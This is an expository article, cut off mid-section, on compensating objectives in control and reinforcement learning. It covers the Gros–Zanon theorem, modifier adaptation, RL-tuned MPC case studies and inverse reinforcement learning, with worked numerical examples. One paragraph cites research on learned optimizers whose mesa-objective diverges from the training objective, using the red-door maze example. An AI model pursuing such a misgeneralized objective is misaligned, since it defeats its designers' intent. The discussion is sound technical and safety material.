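# Learned objectives that compensate for errors in a world model, and what they mean for value learning

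## Objectives, world models and planners

A planner is a procedure that turns an objective and a model of the world into actions. The objective scores outcomes, and the world model gives the probability of each outcome after each action. Route-finding software and factory controllers fit this description. Economists and psychologists often describe people the same way, as choosing whatever they expect to turn out best given their beliefs.

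A planner's objective and its world model can each be wrong, and an error in one can hide an error in the other. If engineers tune the objective until the planner behaves well but leave the world model inaccurate, the tuned objective may contain corrections for the model's errors, so nobody can safely read it as what the engineers wanted. Learning a person's preferences by watching her is difficult for the same reason, because her actions depend on her beliefs as well as her preferences. The question is when an observer or designer can separate the objective from the world model, and what goes wrong when a system mistakes a mixture of the two for the objective alone.

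### Markov decision processes

The usual setting for such questions is the Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of choice over time under uncertainty. It consists of:

- a set of states $s$, each a full description of the situation at one moment;
- a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, the chance that state $s'$ comes next after action $a$ in state $s$;
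- a reward $r(s,a)$, the number earned on average by taking $a$ in $s$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, treats this as a requirement that the state include anything from the past that still affects the future. Control engineers usually write a cost where machine learning researchers write a reward. Cost is reward with the sign reversed, so minimising total cost is the same task as maximising total reward.

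The textbook's example is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. In either state it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and on a low battery it can also return to base and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. A search on a low battery may run the battery flat. If it does, the robot brings in nothing, someone has to rescue and recharge it, and the reward is −3. The textbook leaves the other quantities as symbols. For illustration, suppose that a successful search brings in 2 cans and a wait brings in 1, that a search on a high battery leaves it high with probability 1/3, that a search on a low battery doesn't run it flat with probability 0.6, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9.

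A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its value function $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total discounted reward to expect from state $s$ onward under that policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same total when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. Without the superscript, $V$ and $Q$ stand for the values under the best policy. They obey the Bellman equation. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to, and a state is worth as much as the best action available in it:

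$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a).$$

The best policy takes the action with the highest $Q$ in every state. $V$ and $Q$ are defined in terms of each other. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and machine learning researchers infer preferences, give the standard result that the equation has exactly one solution, which repeated substitution reaches from any starting guess. So the reward, transition probabilities and discount factor determine the values and, except for ties, the policy.

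For the can robot, the optimal value is 12.5 when the battery is high and 11.25 when it is low. On a low battery, recharging has a $Q$ of 11.25, waiting 11.13 and searching 10.58. The best policy is therefore to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low.

### Planning with a world model

That calculation used the true probabilities, $P$. A real planner has only its world model, $\hat{P}$, so it solves the same equation with $\hat{P}$ in place of $P$.

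If the planner's world model wrongly predicts that searches on a low battery end safely nine times in ten, and the reward for every outcome stays the same, the planner sends the robot out on a low battery. Starting from a high battery, it forecasts a total reward of about 16.2, but the robot earns only about 8.7. The correct plan would earn 12.5. Somebody who could not correct the model could still repair the behaviour by raising the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 10. The planner would then send the robot home to recharge, even though the model's probabilities would still be wrong. The extra 7 points compensate for the model's error about batteries and don't reflect any increase in the harm a rescue does to the people in the office. An objective altered in this way is a *compensating objective*. Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Data-driven Economic NMPC using Reinforcement Learning*, proved that,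 under certain conditions, changing the objective can compensate for the errors in any wrong model.

Few practical problems are small enough to solve exactly. Model predictive control (MPC), which engineers use in robotics, process control and energy systems, solves a simplified problem over and over. Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, set out the simplifications. The controller plans only from the state it is in now, it looks a fixed number of steps $N$ ahead, and it usually replaces the random environment with a deterministic model $f$. In cost form, it solves

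$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{N-1}} \left[\, \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{i}\, c(x_i,a_i) \;+\; \gamma^{N}\,\bar{V}(x_N) \right], \qquad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,a_i), \quad x_0 = s,$$

where the $x_i$ are predicted states, the $a_i$ planned actions and $c$ the cost of each step. The terminal cost $\bar{V}$ stands in for everything beyond the horizon. The controller carries out $a_0$, throws the rest of the plan away, measures the new state and starts again. A heating controller, say, might plan a day's heating hour by hour, apply the first hour's setting, and plan afresh an hour later from a new thermometer reading. This gives an action in every state, so it is a policy, although nobody ever writes the policy out.

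*GP--RL--MPC* (2026) explains that computing demands and growing uncertainty about the prediction keep practical horizons short, so the terminal cost $\bar{V}$ has to account for long-term consequences. Reiter and colleagues report that designers often choose this cost by rule of thumb and that setting it to zero is common. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (Reinhardt, Anand and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats economic MPC, whose cost is a quantity such as energy or money, as a workable heuristic for solving an MDP approximately.

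Replanning limits the harm from a wrong model because each plan starts from the measured state, so earlier prediction errors do not accumulate. Some harm remains because the planner still uses $f$ to compare actions. Gros and Zanon warn that fitting the model more closely to data need not produce the best policy when the model cannot match the real system, and can even make things worse.

### Three meanings of "the objective"

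The *evaluative objective* is the reward or cost by which the designer, or the person concerned, would judge the results. The *planning objective* is the one the planner optimises. For example, the owner of a heated building cares about comfort and the bill, but the controller may minimise something else, such as the squared distance from 20 degrees, because optimisation software handles such functions well. Reiter and colleagues use separate symbols for the environment's cost and the controller's cost. They write that the two commonly coincide, but that a designer may substitute a function that is easier to compute with.

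Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, made the same distinction for learning agents and complained that researchers seldom ask whether the agent's reward should equal the designer's. They argue that the two should often differ, because an agent with a limited planning depth or a poor model can do better by the designer's measure if it pursues a different reward. This is hard to reconcile with the advice in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Under that advice, a chess program should not earn points for taking pieces, because it may take pieces and lose the game.

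The two positions are probably closer than they look. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the evaluative objective, so they too would justify a different reward only by some defect in the agent. They disagree with the textbook about how often real agents have such defects and whether changing the reward is an appropriate way to address them.

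The evaluative objective may not be written down anywhere. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue that the reward function a designer writes is only evidence of what she wants. She writes it with certain situations in mind, and in new ones it may lead to behaviour she would reject.

The objective that an observer infers from watching the robot can differ from both the owner's objective and the planner's. After the can robot is repaired, a rescue scores −3 in the owner's objective and −10 in the planner's. An observer who knew what the cans were worth, and assumed the planner used the true odds, could conclude from the robot's trips home only that the penalty for a rescue is greater than about 1.3.

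Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use similar terms for trained systems that themselves plan. The "base objective" is the criterion by which training selects a system, the "mesa-objective" is what the resulting system actively optimises, and the "behavioral objective" is what a perfect inference from its behaviour would recover. They imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching doors and reaching red things produce the same behaviour in those mazes, but different behaviour once the doors are blue. The base objective corresponds only loosely to the evaluative objective used here, because programmers specify it and the two match only if they specify it well.

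### Inferring an objective from behaviour

A planner takes a reward function and looks for a good policy, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with behaviour and infers the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed IRL as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, describes the data as a log of states, actions and next states without rewards. For example, a labour economist may have records of which job offers workers accepted, and a robotics engineer may have recordings of expert drivers. Econometricians have studied this problem for decades as dynamic discrete choice, and Kang proves that the standard models of the two fields are, with suitable scaling, the same model.

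The method works at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate a 360-million-parameter preference function over routes. Recommendations based on that function improved route quality by 16–24%.

To run the inference an observer needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a reward leads to behaviour. People in the same situation do not always do the same thing, so the usual choice is a noisy version of picking the best action:

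$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}},$$

where a larger $\sigma$ means noisier choices. Under this rule the frequencies of different actions reveal how far apart their $Q$ values lie. But $Q$ has two things inside it, the reward and the probabilities the person expects. To get the reward out, the observer has to ascribe some beliefs to her. Economists commonly assume *rational expectations*, meaning that her beliefs match the actual probabilities, which Rawat and Rust call a strong assumption.

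A woman works on the fourth floor and always takes the stairs. She may dislike lifts, in which case her reward for riding is low. Or she may have nothing against lifts but think this one is likely to break down with her inside. Her reward for riding is then ordinary, but her world model assigns a substantial probability to getting stuck between floors, which she minds no more than anyone else would. In both cases, the $Q$ of the lift is lower than the $Q$ of the stairs, so she takes the stairs. Watching her do this for another year would not show which explanation is right.

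An observer who assumes she knows the lift is reliable will infer that she dislikes lifts in both cases. If she actually fears a breakdown, the observer has mistaken her belief about the lift for a preference. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, describes the same problem in that field, where the learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints if the analyst's description of the situation leaves out something relevant. Inferring beliefs from behaviour is no safer, because an agent's actions only partly reveal its world model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines this problem.

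In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give an example similar to the lift. Someone takes a roundabout walk past a closed noodle shop and ends up eating at a vegetarian café. He may have taken the long way to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop, or he may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was shut. They also point out that a model can predict behaviour accurately without identifying the person's preferences. For example, it could correctly predict that a smoker will smoke today but miss that she wishes she could stop.

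The two explanations for why the woman takes the stairs lead to different predictions once an engineer overhauls the lift and she hears about it. If she feared a breakdown, she will probably start to ride the lift, and if she dislikes lifts, she will keep taking the stairs. A building assistant that had learned "dislikes lifts" from her past behaviour would send her to the stairs in either case.

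## How a changed cost makes a wrong model plan well

Raising the can robot's rescue penalty from 3 to 10 made the robot go home to recharge, but the planner's forecasts were still wrong. It would still value a search on a low battery at about 11.0, but the true value is 10.6. Gros and Zanon found a way to change the objective that corrects both the behaviour and the forecasts for nearly any model. They work with costs, so lower numbers are better from here on.

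### A risky action at the wrong price

Suppose a maintenance crew can patch a worn pump or replace it. Replacement always works, but patches fail half the time. The crew's planning software has a world model in which patches fail one time in ten. Patching costs 1, plus another 10 if the patch fails. Replacement costs 4 in situation A, where the pump is small, and 8 in situation B, where it is large.

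The true expected cost of patching is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the crew should replace the small pump and patch the large one. The software computes this cost as 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, so it recommends patching both. In situation A the crew then pays 6 on average for a job that could have cost 4.

We can fix this without changing the model by setting the up-front cost of patching to 5. The software will add 0.1 × 10 = 1 for expected failures, which brings the total to 6, the true expected cost of patching.

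| Model and cost used | Computed cost of patching | Situation A (replacement costs 4) | Situation B (replacement costs 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True model, true cost | 1 + 5 = 6 | replace | patch |
| Wrong model, true cost | 1 + 1 = 2 | patch (an error) | patch |
| Wrong model, modified cost | 5 + 1 = 6 | replace | patch |

The new up-front cost of 5 is the true cost of a patch, 1, plus a correction of 4. The correction is the cost of a failure, 10, times the amount by which the model understates the probability of failure, 0.4. Any up-front cost between 3 and 7 would have produced the right choice in both situations, but only 5 also gives the right expected cost.

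### The theorem

In a problem with many steps, a bad outcome matters because of the state it leads to, so the value of the next state takes the place of the 10. Write $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the value functions of the real system, computed with the true probabilities $P$ and the true cost $c$. Gros and Zanon define the modified cost as

$$\hat{c}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s').$$

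This is the same subtraction as with the pump. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the true long-run cost of the action, and the sum is the part that the planner will add by itself when it looks one step ahead with its own model. Replacing $Q^*$ by its Bellman equation gives an equivalent form:

$$\hat{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[P(s' \mid s,a) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\right] V^*(s').$$

The correction is therefore the difference in long-run cost between where the action really leads and where the model predicts it will lead. Confusing two equally good states requires no correction, but overlooking a small chance of disaster may require a large one. If the model is exact, the correction is zero and $\hat{c}$ equals $c$.

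Now give the planner the wrong model, the modified cost and $V^*$ as its terminal cost. Over a horizon of $N$ steps it solves

$$\hat{V}_N(s) = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[\gamma^N V^*(\hat{s}_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^k\, \hat{c}(\hat{s}_k, \pi(\hat{s}_k))\right], \qquad \hat{s}_0 = s,$$

where the $\hat{s}_k$ are the states that the model predicts. The theorem states that, under a condition on those predicted states, $\hat{V}_N$ equals $V^*$, the planner's best policy is the real system's optimal policy $\pi^*$, and its value for each first action is $Q^*(s,a)$. This holds for every horizon, however short.

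### Why the model cancels

The proof needs little more than careful bookkeeping. Take a horizon of two steps. The planner starts in $s$, takes action $a_0$, predicts state $\hat{s}_1$, takes $a_1$ and predicts $\hat{s}_2$. Averaged over the model's predictions, the total it adds up is

$$\underbrace{Q^*(s,a_0) - \gamma V^*(\hat{s}_1)}_{\text{cost of } a_0} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma Q^*(\hat{s}_1,a_1) - \gamma^2 V^*(\hat{s}_2)}_{\text{cost of } a_1} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma^2 V^*(\hat{s}_2)}_{\text{terminal cost}}.$$

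The terminal cost cancels the $-\gamma^2 V^*(\hat{s}_2)$ just before it. The remaining terms regroup as

$$Q^*(s,a_0) + \gamma\left[Q^*(\hat{s}_1,a_1) - V^*(\hat{s}_1)\right].$$

The quantity in brackets is the *advantage* of $a_1$, written $A^*(\hat{s}_1,a_1)$. When the numbers are costs, it measures how much the long-run cost rises if the planner takes $a_1$ instead of the best action, so it is zero for the best action and never negative.

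With more steps the same thing happens at each one. The value subtracted at the end of a step joins the $Q^*$ of the next step to make an advantage, and the terminal cost removes the last leftover. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For any policy $\pi$ the planner's total becomes

$$\hat{V}^{\pi}_N(s) = Q^*(s,\pi(s)) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \gamma^k A^*(\hat{s}_k,\pi(\hat{s}_k))\right].$$

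The real system's optimal policy $\pi^*$ minimises $Q^*(s,\pi(s))$, giving $V^*(s)$, and makes every advantage zero. No policy can make any of these terms smaller, so $\pi^*$ minimises the whole sum, and the minimum is $V^*(s)$. If the planner takes some other first action $a$ and then acts optimally, the advantages are again zero and the total is $Q^*(s,a)$.

The wrong model still determines which future states the planner considers, but this doesn't matter because the optimal policy has zero advantage in all of them. The argument also holds for the deterministic models that MPC usually uses, because a plan can include the best action for each predicted state.

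### Conditions on the model's predictions

The cancellation only makes sense if the cancelled quantities are finite. Gros and Zanon therefore require, for every starting state to which the theorem applies and every step $k$, that

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[V^*(\hat{s}_k)\right]\right| < \infty \quad \text{when the planner follows } \pi^*.$$

Control engineers often write a hard limit as an infinite cost. If a tank must never overflow, $V^*$ is infinite in any state from which an overflow is unavoidable. A model may be badly wrong about the tank and still satisfy the condition, unless it predicts that the optimal policy will overflow the tank when in reality that policy never would. In their learning experiments, Gros and Zanon use large finite penalties for breaking these limits because a learning algorithm cannot use infinite ones.

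A planner with an infinitely long horizon can drop the terminal cost, but only if $\gamma^N \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[V^*(\hat{s}_N)]$ shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. Gros and Zanon interpret this condition as a kind of stability, in which the model's predictions must not diverge under the optimal policy. They illustrate it with a linear-quadratic problem, where the next state depends linearly on the state and action and the cost is quadratic. This is one of the few settings where the modified cost has an exact formula.

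In their example the real system follows $s' = s + a$, the cost of each step is $s^2 + 2a^2$, and there is no discounting. The best action is $a = -s/2$, which halves the distance to zero at each step, and the total cost from $s$ is $2s^2$. The planner has the wrong model $s' = 2s + a$. The formula for the modified cost gives

$$\hat{c}(s,a) = -5s^2 - 4sa + 2a^2.$$

The true cost penalises states far from zero, whereas the $-5s^2$ term in the modified cost rewards them. The planner still acts correctly. Starting from $s = 1$ with a one-step horizon, it chooses $a = -1/2$, and the modified cost of that step is −2.5. It predicts that the state will move to 1.5, which adds a terminal cost of 4.5. The total is 2, which is the true long-run cost. The state actually moves to 0.5, so the planner chose the right action and forecast the right total cost despite predicting the wrong next state.

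Without the terminal cost, solving the same problem can produce the wrong controller. Under the optimal policy, the model's predicted state grows by half at every step, so the stability condition fails. The equation that engineers solve to find a controller for an infinite-horizon linear-quadratic problem now has two solutions, the optimal $a = -s/2$ and $a = -4s/3$. Standard solvers look for a solution that keeps the model's state from growing, which the second one does. On the real system, the second would cost about $5.1s^2$, more than two and a half times the optimum.

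### What the modified cost contains

To write down $\hat{c}$, an engineer needs $Q^*$ and $V^*$, which means solving the control problem with the true probabilities. An engineer who already had $Q^*$ could choose the action with the lowest $Q^*$ in each state without using a planner. The modified cost works even with a model that predicts the state stays the same after every action. The cost is then $Q^*(s,a) - \gamma V^*(s)$, which contains all the information about the consequences of actions that the planner needs, and the planner still returns the optimal policy wherever $V^*$ is finite.

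So the theorem is an existence result. It shows that a wrong model doesn't by itself rule out optimal behaviour, but it doesn't give an efficient way to find the right cost function. It also implies that a planner may behave optimally even when its model is nonsense and its cost function doesn't resemble anything people want.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system improves its policy from the costs or rewards it receives. It commonly stores what it learns in a deep neural network, and engineers find it hard to certify how such a network will behave. Gros and Zanon proved the theorem to support using an MPC planner instead, which handles limits on states and actions explicitly and has a mature theory of stability. The theorem shows that a sufficiently flexible cost can make up for the planner's simple model.

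The modified cost isn't unique either. Gros and Zanon also prove that, for any bounded function $\lambda$ of the state, adding $\lambda(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[\lambda(s')]$ to the cost of each step and $\lambda$ to the terminal cost leaves the planner's policy unchanged. The added terms telescope to $\lambda$ of the starting state, which no action can change. Machine learning researchers call this *potential shaping*. Control engineers use it to turn a cost into one that is positive everywhere except at a target, which makes stability easier to prove.

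### Planning without the right discount factor

Engineers usually run MPC without discounting, even when the problem they want to solve has a discount factor below 1. Bahari Kordabad, Zanon and Gros (2022), in *Equivalence of Optimality Criteria for Markov Decision Process and Model Predictive Control*, extended the theorem to this case. An undiscounted planner with a finite horizon and a wrong model recovers the optimal policy and values of a discounted problem if its cost is

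$$\hat{c}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\left[V^*(s')\right],$$

again with $V^*$ as the terminal cost. The proof is the same telescoping sum without the powers of $\gamma$. Even a perfect model now needs a changed cost, because the expression reduces to $c(s,a) - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_P[V^*(s')]$. The cost of each step therefore absorbs the owner's preference for early over late rewards, in addition to any errors in the model.

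The first test is an investment problem with a known solution. An investor with capital $s$ produces $5s^{0.34}$, invests part of it as next period's capital and consumes the rest. The cost is minus the logarithm of consumption. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy invests 30.6% of output. The planner looked ten steps ahead without discounting, and its model predicted that only 80% of each investment would become capital. With the modified costs, the planner's policy and values matched the true ones.

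The discounting makes this problem a hard test, but the model error is easy to handle. $V^*$ is a constant plus a multiple of the logarithm of capital, so shrinking next period's capital to 80% changes its value by the same amount whatever the investor does, which doesn't affect the choice. Reinhardt and colleagues and Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Predictive Control and MPC*, prove more generally that the cost doesn't need to change if the model's error shifts the expected value of the next state by the same constant everywhere.

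### An older method from process plants

Process engineers were correcting objectives to compensate for wrong models decades before the theorem, and Gros and Zanon credit them with the idea. In real-time optimisation, software uses a model to compute the best steady operating point for a plant such as a chemical works, and repeats the calculation as measurements come in. The traditional method refits the model to the new measurements and then optimises again.

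Refitting can fail when the model has the wrong structure. According to *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020), convergence to the plant's optimum depends on "model adequacy", which means that at least one setting of the model's parameters must give the model the same optimum as the plant. A model that leaves out an important reaction may have no such setting. *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015) explains that the procedure then settles at a point where the measured slope of the plant's cost is not zero. The operators could therefore lower the cost by changing the operating conditions, but the software no longer recommends a change.

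*Modifier adaptation* changes the objective at each round. *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) traces it to work by Roberts in 1978 and gives the basic rule. If $\phi_p(u)$ is the plant's cost at setting $u$ and $\phi_{\hat{p}}(u)$ is the model's, the next setting is

$$u_{k+1} \in \arg\min_u \left[\phi_{\hat{p}}(u) + \lambda_k^{\top} u\right], \qquad \lambda_k = \nabla\phi_p(u_k) - \nabla\phi_{\hat{p}}(u_k).$$

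The modifier $\lambda_k$ is the slope of the plant's cost minus the slope of the model's cost at the current setting. Adding it to the model's slope gives the corrected cost the same slope as the plant's cost there.

Suppose the plant's cost is $(u-3)^2$ but the model's is $(u-1)^2$. The operators start at the model's optimum, $u = 1$, where the plant's slope is −4 and the model's is 0. The modifier is therefore −4, and minimising $(u-1)^2 - 4u$ gives $u = 3$, the plant's true optimum. At that setting the plant's slope is 0 and the model's is 4, so the modifier stays at −4 and the procedure stops. Without the modifier, the model's optimum would still be $u = 1$. This case takes one round because the two curves have the same curvature. Real plants usually take more rounds.

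The same approach works for limits on temperature, pressure or purity, with an added constant for the gap between the predicted and measured values. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) emphasises that modifier adaptation does not identify a better model of the plant. *Modifier-Adaptation for Real-Time Optimal Periodic Operation* (2023) applies the method to plants that run in repeating cycles, matching the conditions for an optimum over the whole cycle.

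Modifier adaptation needs far less information than the theorem does. It uses the plant's slope at one setting, which operators can estimate by experiment. But it also achieves less, because it finds a setting, or a cycle, that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, whereas the theorem concerns a policy for every state of a system that may behave randomly.

### Learning the cost from experience

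Since nobody can calculate the exact modified cost for a realistic plant, engineers choose a family of costs with adjustable parameters $\theta$ and let RL tune them. The parameters may be the weights on different errors, the margins kept from a limit or the shape of the terminal cost. A common method is Q-learning, which Bahari Kordabad and colleagues write as

$$\delta = c(s,a) + \gamma V_\theta(s') - Q_\theta(s,a), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \zeta\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a).$$

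$V_\theta$ and $Q_\theta$ are the total costs that the planner computes with its current parameters, and $\zeta$ sets the size of the update. If a step has a higher cost than the planner predicted, $\delta$ is positive and the update raises the prediction for that state and action. The updates change the planning cost but not the evaluative cost $c$.

Gros and Zanon write that a setting of the parameters that reproduces the exact modified cost "does not exist in most non-trivial practical cases". They also note that Q-learning may stop at a poor local solution, and that better estimates of $Q$ do not guarantee a better policy. Another reason to keep the family simple is that the planner must solve its optimisation quickly at every step, which is much easier when the cost is bowl-shaped. The exact modified cost need not have that shape, as the $-5s^2$ in the linear-quadratic example shows.

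In Gros and Zanon's first simulation, a planner with a ten-step horizon had to bring two state variables to zero without letting the first fall below it. Its model had the wrong coefficients and left out a random disturbance that kept pushing the first variable below zero. The planner often broke this limit at the start. Learning then changed the parameters until the planner mostly avoided these heavily penalized violations, chiefly by altering the slope of the cost and adding a constant offset to the model. The model's coefficients did not converge to those of the real system, so the improvement didn't come from learning how the system worked. When Gros and Zanon froze the model and let only the cost and limits change, the planner improved mainly by keeping a larger margin from the limits, but it did not do as well as when the model could also change.

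The second simulation is of an industrial evaporator that concentrates a liquid. Product quality requires a concentration of at least 25%. The planner's model treats the feed's flow, concentration and temperature, and the cooling water's temperature, as constants, but they vary at random in the simulated plant. A planner tuned with an existing method for economic MPC ran too close to the quality limit. With RL, the planner learned to keep the concentration higher, and the running cost, including penalties for poor quality, fell by about 7% in the scenario tested.

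Gros and Zanon then repeated the experiment with a simulated plant that behaved exactly as the model predicted, and learning left the parameters almost unchanged. The changes in the main run were therefore probably a response to the model's errors. The comparison doesn't show how much the cost contributed, because the learner could also add a constant to the model. The learned cost was positive everywhere, but only because of potential shaping. When Gros and Zanon reversed the shaping, the economic cost they recovered was not positive everywhere.

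Bahari Kordabad and colleagues measured how far a planner remains from the optimum when its cost is restricted to one family of functions. They simulated an inverted pendulum on a randomly shaken support and gave the planner a simplified linear model with the wrong pendulum length. The planner could adjust that length and the weights of a quadratic cost. After 500 learning steps, its policy and values had moved closer to the optimum, but a gap remained. The exact modified costs for this problem are not quadratic, so no choice of weights could close the gap. When they computed the exact costs numerically and gave them to the planner, the gap disappeared apart from small rounding errors.

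### Tuned costs in 2025 and 2026

Tuning the planning cost against a separate measure of performance is now ordinary practice. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) tunes MPC controllers for a pole balanced on a cart, a chemical reactor and a quadrotor. For each system, a search program tries 40 combinations of cost weights and horizon lengths. It scores each combination with a fixed evaluation cost, averaged over two runs from each of six starting states. The search holds one weight constant, because multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the plan unchanged. It picks the weights that score best, whether or not they match the evaluation cost. *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) describes RL methods that adjust weights, horizons, terminal costs and models while the controller runs.

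Some designs deliberately change the cost to correct for the model's errors. *Intersection of Reinforcement Learning and Bayesian Optimization for Intelligent Control* (2025) adjusts the cost of each step to reflect the difference between the real system's value function and the one the model predicts. Its analysis assumes that the model's error is a function that can be identified perfectly. An engineer who had that function could add it to the model and leave the cost unchanged, so the assumption removes much of the reason for a compensating cost.

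In *Cost-Matching Model Predictive Control for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Humanoid Locomotion*, Cai, Vamvoudakis and colleagues (2026) tuned a planner for a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. The planner uses a simplified model of how forces on the feet change the body's momentum. Solving the planner's optimisation repeatedly during training would have taken too long, so they replayed recorded actions through its model and adjusted the parameters until the predicted total cost matched the measured one.

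Over six trials in which the robot received three sideways pushes and a twist, the trained planner recovered about 31% faster than a hand-tuned one, in 0.037 seconds against 0.053. The size of that gain is uncertain, because there were only six trials and each planner's recovery time had a standard deviation of 0.010 seconds. Overall tracking error fell by only about 1%. These gains can't be credited to the cost function alone, because training also changed the model.

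Tuning sharply raised the weights in the terminal cost, which Cai and colleagues attribute to the planner's short horizon. It slightly lowered the weight on placing the swinging foot accurately, which gave the planner more freedom to keep the whole body balanced. Someone who read the tuned cost as a list of priorities might wrongly conclude that the designers had come to care less about where the robot puts its feet.

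*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli et al., 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the cost, because the model stayed fixed while RL tuned extra cost terms and safety margins. The controller sets the temperature of the water that a simulated district heating network supplies to five heat loads. The controller's model is a neural network trained on past data. The extra terms start at zero, so the planner begins with the actual cost of generating heat. A monitor compares efficiency, cost, demand and broken limits with 35 days of acceptable operation, and tuning begins only when performance has been abnormal for three days.

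They tested three changes. In one, the water left the heating station 1 °C cooler than the controller had requested. In another, demand moved slightly outside the range of the model's training data. In both cases, tuning the extra terms returned performance to normal, and it stayed there after the eighth day. The controller now damped temperature swings and kept further from its limits, and it was slightly less efficient when demand had shifted. The electricity price and the limits followed the same rules as before, so the new penalties reflected the planner's errors, not a change in how much the operator disliked temperature swings.

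The remaining test moved demand much further outside the training data, and tuning the cost and margins did not restore acceptable performance. The theorem guarantees that some cost would have worked, provided its finiteness condition held, but evidently either the available family contained no such cost or the learning algorithm failed to find one. The system then refit the model to new data, which restored performance. At the same time, it reset all the extra cost terms to zero, because they had compensated for the old model's errors and could have distorted decisions made with the new one.

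## Rewards and models tuned for performance

Engineers who tune a controller usually start with an existing cost function and adjust it. Reinforcement learning researchers came to the same practice by asking, more generally, which reward a designer should give an agent that can't plan or learn perfectly.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the question into an optimisation problem. Fix the agent's method of learning and planning, and a range of environments it may face. Give the agent a reward function $r$, place it in one of the environments and record everything that happens as a history $h$. A separate function $F$ scores the history. The optimal reward is

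$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h) \mid \text{the agent pursues } r\right].$$

Here $F$ is the evaluative objective and $r$ is the planning objective. The definition requires only that $r$ produce behaviour that scores well on $F$, so $r$ need not resemble $F$. The best $r$ also depends on the agent, so two agents with different weaknesses may need different rewards for the same task.

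Sorg and colleagues tried this on a simulated bird that hunts for worms in a three-by-three grid. Walls divide the grid into three dead-end corridors, one of which has a worm at its far end. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer's reward is 1 for each worm eaten and 0 for anything else, and the score is the average number of worms eaten per time step. The bird learns its world model by counting how often each action has led to each result.

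In the simplest experiment, the bird sees everything and can learn an accurate model, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead. From the worst position, it must plan eight steps ahead to find a worm. With a shorter horizon, it often finds no plan that leads to a worm, so all its actions look equally good and it moves at random. Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its present situation, and searched for the weights on food and the bonus that led the bird to eat the most worms. The bonus made the bird explore systematically. At some planning depths, it ate at least as many worms as a bird that pursued the designer's reward and planned two steps further.

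Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, tuning the reward no longer helped. Whatever reward the agent is given, the designer scores the resulting policy by the designer's own reward. An unlimited agent that pursues the designer's reward already finds the policy with the highest score, so no other reward can lead it to a better one. The conjecture of Sorg and colleagues about unlimited agents therefore follows, if "unlimited" means that the agent finds the best of all the policies open to it.

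### Two faulty models

Sorg and colleagues then let the bird plan without limit but gave it a faulty way of modelling the world. In one experiment, it could see a worm only when it stood on the same square. It still treated what it saw as a full description of the situation, so it had no memory of which corridors it had checked.

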